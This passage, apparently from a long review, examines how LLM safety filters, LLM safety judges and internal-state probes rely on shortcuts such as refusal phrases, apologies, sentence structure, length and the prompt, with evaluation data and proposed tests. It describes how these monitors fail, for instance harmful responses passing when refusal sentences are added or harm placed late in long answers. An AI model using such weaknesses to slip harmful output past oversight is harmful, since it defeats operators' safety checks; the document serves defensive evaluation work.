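where K is the cross-entropy of the "keep" group on the normal answers, R is the cross-entropy of the "remove" group on the mistaken ones, and P is a penalty that grows with the size of the "remove" group. Without the penalty, training could remove far more of the filter than necessary. The gates take a few hours to train on one processor, and the finished filter runs as fast as before.

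They applied the method to seven filters and switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. They measured failures with a flip rate, the share of all harmful responses that a filter flagged as written but passed when the researchers added at least one of three refusal sentences. The mean rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuard's test set, from 20.35% to 4.14% on the Aegis2.0 test set, and from 17.00% to 4.00% on BeaverTails, which they had not used to train the gates.

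The filters lost little accuracy on unedited responses. On WildGuard's test set, their mean F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.750. Five of the filters also report whether a response is a refusal. Their F1 on this task changed by at most 2.1 points, and the share of real refusals they recognised fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. This suggests that recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety depend on partly different components.

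F1 barely changed, but the filters flagged more responses. Mean recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, and the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged, calculated from the published scores, rose from about 3.7% to 5.8%. Some of the drop in failures could therefore have come from making the filters stricter in general. Lowering the original filters' thresholds until they produced the same number of false alarms would show how much, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

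The tests also used the same three refusal sentences as the gate training, so they show that the remedy works on new responses, but not that it works on new wording. The safest check would be to leave some types of refusal out of the gate training and test only on those.

The results also depend on which kind of component is switched off. In one filter, switching off neurons alone eliminated the failures but reduced F1 from 0.76 to 0.42. Switching off attention heads alone kept F1 at 0.77, but more than 40% of the failures remained. Switching off some of both left about 8% of the failures and kept F1 at 0.76. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a few attention heads in GPT-2 carried most of the cue from an actor's name, but refusal language takes many forms and seems to be spread more widely through a filter.

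### Language models as safety judges

Developers increasingly use general-purpose language models to judge which responses are safe, both to label training data and to compare finished chatbots. If tone affects these judgments, any filter trained on the resulting labels will learn to rely on tone too.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families, all in use in 2024. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and several chatbots answered them. The researchers grouped the answers into 2,303 pairs. A judge had to say which answer in a pair was safer, or call it a tie.

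Their tie test pairs each response with a copy that differs in one superficial way, such as an added apology or longer phrasing. The two are equally safe, so the right answer is always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks the altered copy minus the percentage in which it picks the original. A judge that picked the altered copy in 60 of 100 pairs, the original in 10 and a tie in 30 would score +50. A score of zero means that the judge picked the two versions equally often, though it may still have picked a winner in some pairs. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the response that came first.

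Nine of the eleven judges strongly preferred the copy with the apology, with scores from +39 to +97. One had almost no preference (−2), and one preferred the copy without the apology (−49). For longer phrasing, scores ranged from −25 to +8, and seven judges preferred the shorter copy.

The tie test exaggerates how much a cue would matter in practice. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny preference for apologies can decide every comparison. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore also had each judge compare responses from two different chatbots, then altered all of one chatbot's responses and checked how much its win rate changed. Adding an apology typically raised the win rate by about 6 points, and by as much as 15, but for one judge it lowered the rate by 8. Longer phrasing changed the rate by less than 2.5 points for every judge.

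The result for length doesn't necessarily contradict earlier studies in which judges favoured longer answers, because those answers could also contain more information. Here, a language model made each response wordier under instructions to add nothing new, which comes closer to isolating length itself. The researchers checked only some of the rewrites by hand, and the result for judges doesn't show that a filter trained on responses of unequal length would also be unaffected by wordiness.

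Developers need to measure a judge's agreement with people separately from its sensitivity to cues such as tone. If most of the safe responses in a test contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by detecting apologies. The judges agreed with the human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models usually agreed more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to superficial changes.

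Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. Voting helps only if the judges have different biases. Suppose three judges each prefer the apologetic copy 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority will then prefer it 78% of the time, more often than any one judge does. If the three prefer it 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, the majority has no overall preference.

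The most reliable jury had three members, chosen because they were fairly robust or had opposite biases. It was much less sensitive to superficial changes than the typical single judge and did better than juries of all the larger or all the smaller models, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its decisions. It agreed with people on 70% of pairs, compared with 71% for the best single judge. The researchers chose its members after seeing how each judge did on the same tests, so a jury chosen this way would probably do somewhat worse on new cues or new responses.

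They suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of which response is safer. They didn't test this, but it seems sensible because a judge answering a narrow question has less reason to rely on a general impression of safety.

Newer judges appear to be less biased, though the evidence comes from general tasks rather than safety. On the benchmark of 12 types of bias in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), an old model scored 35.2 for overall susceptibility to bias, while two models from 2025 scored 10.2 and 11.8. Safety judgments also remain unreliable in other ways. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that language models judged obvious harms such as violence more reliably than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. A response's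 language and style could affect how consistent a judge was. Different judges also often disagreed about the same response, so a filter's training labels depend partly on which judge the developer chooses.

### Probes that read a model's internal states

Probes, which Chun and colleagues used to check whether a classifier still revealed an article's outlet, can also serve as safety monitors. They use numbers a language model already computes while processing a text, so they need much less computation than a separate filter. Most safety probes check the user's request rather than the model's response, but a model often refuses a harmful request. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a graphic description of domestic violence, which the model refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests scored it 0.998, while another trained to predict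 harmful responses scored it 0.069.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether input probes recognise harm or only the phrasing of harmful requests. They trained probes to separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts, the latter including ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a random split. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%, so the collections were easy to separate without understanding the requests.

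One test of whether the probes relied on sentence structure used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a weapon might become one about baking bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to change their sentence structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Other types of probe, and probes on other layers of the model, had similar problems with unfamiliar or rewritten prompts.

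The low scores on the rewrites are strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't also paraphrase the harmful prompts. A probe that called every paraphrase harmless would have scored 100% in this test but would be useless as a safety monitor, and only paraphrased harmful prompts could reveal that.

The probes also caught at most 43% of the harmful prompts in two collections that were absent from their training data, and in some cases almost none. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, whereas the new harmful prompts were mostly commands, like the harmless training prompts. The probes may therefore have learned to tell questions from commands. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a programming question about killing a process.

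When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not detect this understanding. They tested this only on the original collections, however, so it is unknown whether direct questions are also less affected by sentence structure.

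Li and colleagues' results are more favourable to probes. Their probes for harmful requests had an AUC of 0.873 to 0.886 on prompts from a new source, compared with 0.607 for a word-count model, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of score, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold. That accuracy can fall sharply on new data even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, as happened with Verma's DistilBERT.

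In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would give a harmful response. Its AUC on one model was 0.983 overall and 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so it had learned more than which requests were harmful. They first had to fix two shortcuts in their earlier data. Item numbers in the prompts had been correlated with the label, and the same requests had appeared in both the training and test sets. Language-model judges still labeled the responses, and the probe may have learned to predict the judges' errors.

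### Adding an instruction before reading the probe

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make input probes work better on unfamiliar data by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asked the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe read the model's internal state at the end of the instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer.

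They tested these instruction-conditioned probes on three language models and 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contained malicious prompts. Each time, they left one collection out of training and measured how well the probe ranked that collection's malicious prompts above a shared set of harmless prompts. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, compared with a probe that had no added text.

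| Added text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Classify as "A" or "B", with no meaning given | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

The meaningless labels helped about as much as the meaningful ones. David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from asking the model to classify the message, whatever the categories are. Model C gained little, probably because its probe was already good without any added text.

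Naming the categories mattered more when the probe could wrongly flag only 1% of harmless prompts, which is closer to how a real monitor operates. Under this limit, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised recall from 31% to 51% on model A and from 18% to 42% on model B, so the probes still missed about half of the malicious prompts. With the meaningless labels, recall on model A fell to 22%.

The classification format also seems to matter less for probes that combine information from the whole text instead of reading a single position. The researchers report that added instructions improved these probes in 92% of comparisons. But that figure includes comparisons where the added text was an unrelated fact or a general request to read carefully, and these helped about as much as asking for a classification. These probes may benefit just from having more text after the user's message.

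David and Fomin don't claim that their probes recognise harmfulness itself. They also didn't test the probes on harmless rewrites like those of Wang and colleagues. Such a test would show whether the added instruction makes a probe less dependent on sentence structure or only better at ranking unfamiliar attacks.

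## Length, truncation and source controls in output safety filters

Length and source cues can also mislead safety filters. Most news classifiers read a finished article once, but many filters check a response repeatedly while the language model is still writing it, so that the operator can stop a harmful answer before the user has read much of it. The length problem in these streaming filters comes from the number of checks as well as from the training texts.

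### Why repeated checks flag more long responses

Suppose a filter wrongly flags harmless text in a fraction a of its checks, and a single alarm stops the response. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a filter wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1% of checks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% after 100 checks and 63% after 1,000. A filter that runs after every token could therefore block most long harmless answers even with a low error rate per check.

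In practice, checks are far from independent because consecutive ones cover nearly the same text. One alarming phrase may cause false alarms in 20 checks in a row, but it can only block the response once. If every check of a response gave the same result, the false-alarm rate would stay at a, however long the response was.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with an earlier one, Kelp. Both use the internal states of the language model writing the response. Kelp judges a finished response by its score at the last token and an unfinished one by the highest score so far, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. On harmless answers to WildGuard's prompts, switching from the last score to the highest made false alarms about two to three times as common. Kelp's false-alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 7.5%, from 3.0% to 8.4%, and from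 3.7% to 6.7% for the three language models tested. Two or three independent checks would have caused the same increase. Kelp scored every token, but the correlation between its scores kept the increase much smaller than it would have been with that many independent checks.

A filter can also go wrong because the text is unfinished. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a false alarm whenever a filter flagged a harmless response at any point. On their StreamSafe collection, the WildGuard filter did this for 45% of harmless responses, but its F1 on complete responses was 95.4%. If the collection has at least as many harmless responses as harmful ones, that F1 requires a false-alarm rate below 10% on complete responses. In that case, most of the false alarms must have come from partial responses that the filter would have passed once they were complete. StreamSafe includes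 the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which may discuss a dangerous request at length before the model declines it.

Yu and colleagues trained their own filter, SentGuard, on unfinished responses and ran it once per sentence instead of once per token. Its overall false-alarm rate was 7.41%, though on BeaverTails its rate was 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for Llama Guard 4. The filters also differed in their training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much checking less often helped. Measuring that would require running the same filter at both intervals.

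### Alarm rules and the length of the response

Developers can also require more evidence before raising an alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only after two unsafe tokens in a row. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that detectors based on the highest token score often reacted to isolated words in harmless conversations. Requiring several parts of the text to support an alarm improved recall by 35.55% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

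However, a filter whose rule requires too much evidence will miss short harmful answers. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (*HaloGuard 2.0*, 2026) point out that a rule based on a long run of high scores can never flag a response of one to three tokens. This barely affects overall benchmark scores because such responses are rare in most tests. Their filter flags a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70.

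TRACE instead adds up risk over the whole response. If qᵢ is the risk contributed by token i, the total after t tokens is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

This has the same form as the false-alarm formula, and it can only rise as the response gets longer. If every token of a harmless response contributed a risk of 0.05%, the total risk would pass TRACE's threshold of 0.5 after 1,386 tokens. Training pushes the contributions of harmless tokens towards zero, but small errors still accumulate.

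Garg and colleagues therefore tested both detectors at different response lengths. They set each detector's threshold to give the highest recall with at most 5% false alarms on validation data, and kept it fixed for the test. They then sorted the harmless test responses by length into five groups of about equal size, and did the same for the harmful ones. On S-Eval, a collection of safety-test prompts, most of each detector's false alarms came from the longest fifth of harmless responses. If a detector's overall false-alarm rate is 5%, its rate in that fifth is above 12.5%. The pattern was less consistent on WildGuard's prompts.

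The number of checks may not be the only cause. Judging by stock phrases, 50% to 85% of the models' answers to the S-Eval prompts that had originally received safe responses were refusals, compared with 23% to 31% for WildGuard. Refusals are usually short and easy to recognise as harmless, so the longest fifth on S-Eval may have been mostly real answers to risky questions, which are harder to judge at any length. Scoring the long responses only once, at the end, would help separate the two explanations. If most of the false alarms disappeared, repeated checking would be the main cause.

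An overall false-alarm rate can hide poor performance on long answers. Developers should report false alarms, recall and the number of responses separately for several length bands. They can also set a separate threshold for each band, as Ozaman did for finished Kazakh texts. A streaming filter runs before the final length of a response is known, so its threshold has to depend on the number of tokens generated so far. For example, a developer could allow alarms on 1% of harmless validation responses during the first 200 tokens and on another 0.5% during each later block of 200, then choose the lowest threshold for each block that keeps alarms within these limits.

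A smaller false-alarm budget makes the filter slower to react. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), Qwen3Guard-Stream detected harmful text after a median of 7 tokens with a 5% false-alarm budget and 17 tokens with a 1% budget. Raising the threshold late in a response similarly slows detection of harm that starts there, because the harmful text needs a higher score to be flagged.

Developers can reduce a length cue learned in training by matching lengths across classes, as they would for news. Garg and colleagues balanced harmful responses, refusals and other harmless responses in their WildGuard training data, but didn't match lengths across these groups. A stricter dataset would pair harmful instructions with harmless ones of similar length and layout, and short refusals with short harmful answers.

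### Judging a response by its opening

Cutting every response to the same length would remove most of the length cue, as it does for news articles, but it could also remove some of the evidence of harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models answer about 6,000 prompts. A language model then labelled 3.66% of the 41,944 responses as complying with a malicious request.

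Five classifiers were trained on full responses and tested on openings of different lengths. With only the first 30% of a response, they reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response average precision. For four of the five, most of the gain from adding the response came from its first 10%.

These percentages overstate how informative the openings are, because the classifiers also received the prompt. The table shows average precision with no response and with the full response. Random guessing would score about 0.036.

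| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and full response | Share reached with the prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| Laya | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |

Laya, for example, reached 72% of its full-response score with the prompt alone. Llama Guard 3 is better evidence about response openings because it could detect almost nothing from the prompt alone. With the first 30% of the response, its average precision was about 0.78, or 88% of its full-response score.

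The labels also make early decisions easier, because they mainly measure whether a model complied with a request, and compliance is often clear from the first few words. A live filter also can't tell when it has reached 30% of an unfinished response. The researchers tested fixed openings and did not run a monitor that decides whether to stop or continue, so they couldn't measure how much harmful text would reach a user.

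*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tests LeanGuard, an encoder-based filter with 395 million parameters. Even with its input limited to 512 tokens, LeanGuard matched the average F1 of 82.05% achieved by a larger filter that writes out its reasoning. That average gives equal weight to harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, so it doesn't specifically test shortened responses. Na also notes that most public benchmarks contain short texts or put the decisive content early. The 512-token limit is therefore enough for these benchmarks, but the result doesn't show that it is enough for long answers.

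### What an average hides

A filter can miss all the harm that appears late in responses and score almost as well as one that catches most of it, if the test contains few such examples. In Lenin and colleagues' first training collection, 97.8% of the 144,721 harmful responses were harmful from the first token. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful responses in the same proportions, so that 22 become harmful only later. A filter that catches 90% of both kinds has a recall of 90%. If another filter reads only the openings and catches 90% of the 978 that are harmful from the start but none of the 22 late ones, its recall is 88%.

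How early a filter can detect harm varies greatly between datasets. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 77% of harmful responses from SafeRLHF within the first sentence and 98% within six. On WildGuard's test set, it flagged only 34% within the first sentence and 67% within six. The filter may have missed some of the remaining third even with the full response, but a developer who had tested only on SafeRLHF would have expected six sentences to be enough.

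Checking the opening of a response is still useful because the operator can stop the response at once if the opening is clearly harmful. The filter has to keep checking if the opening looks harmless, and a final check of the whole response can catch harm that only becomes clear from several passages together. Developers can also use shortened responses for diagnosis by scoring the prompt with an empty response, then with the first tenth of the full response, and so on. If the score is already high with an empty response and hardly changes afterwards, it probably depends on the prompt rather than the response.

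To test for late harm directly, developers need responses in which they know where the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues created such responses for a second round of training, in which 51% of the harmful responses began with harmless text. Developers should report recall separately for harm that begins early, midway and late in the response.

### Harmful passages in long texts

Even a filter that reads the whole text can miss a harmful passage surrounded by harmless ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, combined harmful and harmless sentences from online posts and asked three general-purpose language models to list the harmful ones. In one experiment, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences, and both recall and precision fell.

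The fall in recall is the better evidence of dilution. Precision would fall anyway as harmful sentences became a smaller share of the text, as it did in Verma's test on new subject categories. Recall doesn't depend on this share, so its decline means the models missed more of the harmful sentences.

Checking each sentence separately avoids dilution but causes many more false alarms. When Llama 3 judged comments from one collection individually, it caught 98.4% of the toxic ones. It also flagged 37.5% of all comments, although only 10.8% were toxic, so it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if errors were independent, a harmless text of ten sentences would have a 97% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence. Separate checks also miss harm that depends on several sentences together.

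These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were not specifically trained as filters. The sentences came from unrelated posts, and listing every harmful sentence is harder than deciding whether a text contains any. The exact losses may therefore not apply to safety filters, but the experiment is easy to repeat with one. A developer can take responses with a known harmful passage, add increasing amounts of harmless text on the same topic, and measure recall at each length.

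The position of the passage should vary too. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models generally found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning. But in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), which tested safety filters on harmful prompts with added filler, several filters did worse when the decisive part came early in a long prompt. The two studies differ in models, texts and tasks, so neither pattern is a safe assumption for a new filter.

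### The prompt as a source cue

The language model that wrote a response and the user's prompt that accompanies it can both act as source cues for a safety filter, much as an outlet's name can for a news classifier. If most answers to dangerous questions in the training data are harmful, the filter can score well by recognising dangerous questions without assessing the answers.

In streaming filters, training further encourages this shortcut. When a training response is labeled harmful from its first token, the filter has to predict "harmful" before reading any meaningful part of the response. The prompt is then almost the only evidence available, so training rewards the filter for relying on it.

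Lenin and colleagues tested whether their filter ignored the responses it was meant to judge. They used matched pairs, each consisting of a harmless and a harmful response to the same prompt. Their first filter labeled both responses correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. A filter that ignored the responses would give both the same label and get every pair wrong, and random guessing would get 25% right. They then trained the filter further on 106,043 new responses, about half of them harmful, designed to address its mistakes. Averaging the weights of the old and new versions raised the mean F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6% and reduced false positives by 38%.

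Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 harmless responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and ran the filters to classify the response. The table shows how much the share of responses labelled unsafe rose when the prompt was unsafe.

| Filter | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
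| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

The paper summarises this as 6% for its own filter, LLaDA-Guard, and about 30% for WildGuard and several others. The individual results for the five filters that did worse range from 13 to 42 points.

ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which may explain why the prompt hardly affected them. NemoGuard's result is better evidence that a filter can ignore an irrelevant prompt and still detect harm, because its F1 was 77% on BeaverTails and 92% on SafeRLHF. ShieldGemma's result of zero is weaker evidence because the filter misses many harmful responses at the usual threshold. Its F1 on BeaverTails was between 25% and 69%, depending on the model's size.

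LLaDA-Guard is a generative classifier, like those that Li and colleagues and Kasa and colleagues tested on toxic comments. It hides 15% of the response's tokens and estimates how probable the real ones are, first on the assumption that the response is unsafe and then that it is safe. It averages this over three random selections of tokens. Bayes' rule explains why this should reduce the prompt's influence. The log-odds that a response is unsafe are the sum of three terms:

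- log P(response | prompt, unsafe) − log P(response | prompt, safe)
- log P(prompt | unsafe) − log P(prompt | safe)
- log P(unsafe) − log P(safe)

An ordinary filter learns the total, including the second term, which is the evidence from the prompt alone. LLaDA-Guard uses only the first term, but the prompt can still affect it, which may be why the rise was 6 points rather than zero.

The experiment doesn't prove that the generative method caused the improvement, because the filters also differed in training data and underlying model. Lek and colleagues tested a version of LLaDA-Guard that predicts the label directly, but only on ordinary benchmarks. Changing the prompt can also leave a response that doesn't answer the question, and some filters may react to that mismatch. Attaching the response to a second safe prompt that it doesn't answer would be a useful control.

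### When the filter needs the prompt

Deleting the prompt would remove this cue, but some responses can't be judged without it. "Yes, that amount is safe" can be good advice about a vitamin or dangerously wrong about a poison. Lenin and colleagues' filter therefore reads the prompt as context but scores only the response tokens.

The prompt should affect the filter's verdict only when it changes what the response means or enables. Developers can check this with three kinds of test. The invented filters in the last two columns show why one kind of test isn't enough.

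| Test | Correct behaviour | Filter that uses only the prompt | Filter that uses only the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, one harmless and one harmful response | Verdict changes | Fails | Passes |
| Same self-contained response, different prompts | Verdict stays the same | Fails | Passes |
| Same short reply, whose meaning depends on the prompt | Verdict changes | Passes | Fails |

Responses also need their own labels, separate from those of their prompts. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, the two labels agreed in only 50.46% of cases, mostly because the models responded safely to malicious prompts. Copying each prompt's label to its response would have mislabeled about half the responses. Some of the prompt labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for harmful content, so agreement might be higher in a collection with only one definition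 of harm.

### Holding out the model that wrote the response

Hiding which model wrote a response from a safety filter is harder than hiding the prompt. The model's name rarely appears in the response, so there is usually nothing obvious to delete, and its style is spread across the text.

Lenin and colleagues used several language models to write their training responses so that the filter wouldn't depend on one model's style. However, they used models with reduced safety training for harmful answers and ordinary models for refusals and cautious answers. Unless each model supplies both harmful and harmless responses, a filter could still learn to distinguish the two groups of models, which is the same weakness as in ISOT.

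In Mishra and colleagues' collection, all seven models answered the same prompts, and the share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model. Ranking responses only by their model's rate of harmful responses would give an average precision of about 0.05, compared with 0.036 for guessing, so the model's identity alone is a weak cue in this collection. But all seven models supplied both training and test responses, so the experiment doesn't test how the classifiers would perform on responses from a model not seen in training.

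A generator-held-out test would measure this in the same way that a source-held-out split does for news:

1. Several language models answer the same prompts, and annotators label each response separately.
2. The developer sets aside some prompts for testing.
3. The developer trains one filter with responses from every model and another without responses from model A, using the same number of responses and the same class proportions.
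4. Both filters judge model A's responses to the test prompts.
5. The developer repeats this with each of the other models held out.

Both filters judge the same responses, as in Baly and colleagues' test on unseen outlets, so their scores are directly comparable. Developers should also hold out whole families of models, since related models share training data and probably some stylistic features. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, 43 prompts drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models and from no model outside that family.

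The closest experiment among these studies is in *TRACE*, where Garg and colleagues trained detectors on S-Eval responses from one language model and tested them on responses from another. The table shows F1 on Llama's responses for both completed-response and streaming scores.

| Source of training responses | TRACE, completed | TRACE, streaming | Kelp, completed | Kelp, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
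| Llama | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.919 |
| Qwen | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.779 | 0.909 |
| InternLM | 0.944 | 0.907 | 0.605 | 0.866 |

Garg and colleagues found that TRACE lost at most 0.054 across all six combinations of different training and test models. Kelp's worst score, 0.605, is slightly below the 0.624 it would have got by labelling every response harmful. With the same training, its streaming score was still 0.866, so it had evidently learned to recognise many harmful responses, but its last-token score had become unreliable at the usual threshold. AUC would show how much of the loss came from the threshold and how much from a poorer ranking of the responses.

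The experiment isn't a pure test on a held-out generator, because the researchers trained new detectors on the other model's responses. Both detectors use the internal states of the model they monitor, so the researchers ran those responses through Llama to get the states. They also kept settings they had chosen using Llama's own responses. A text-only filter could be tested more simply by training it once and applying it unchanged to a new model's responses.
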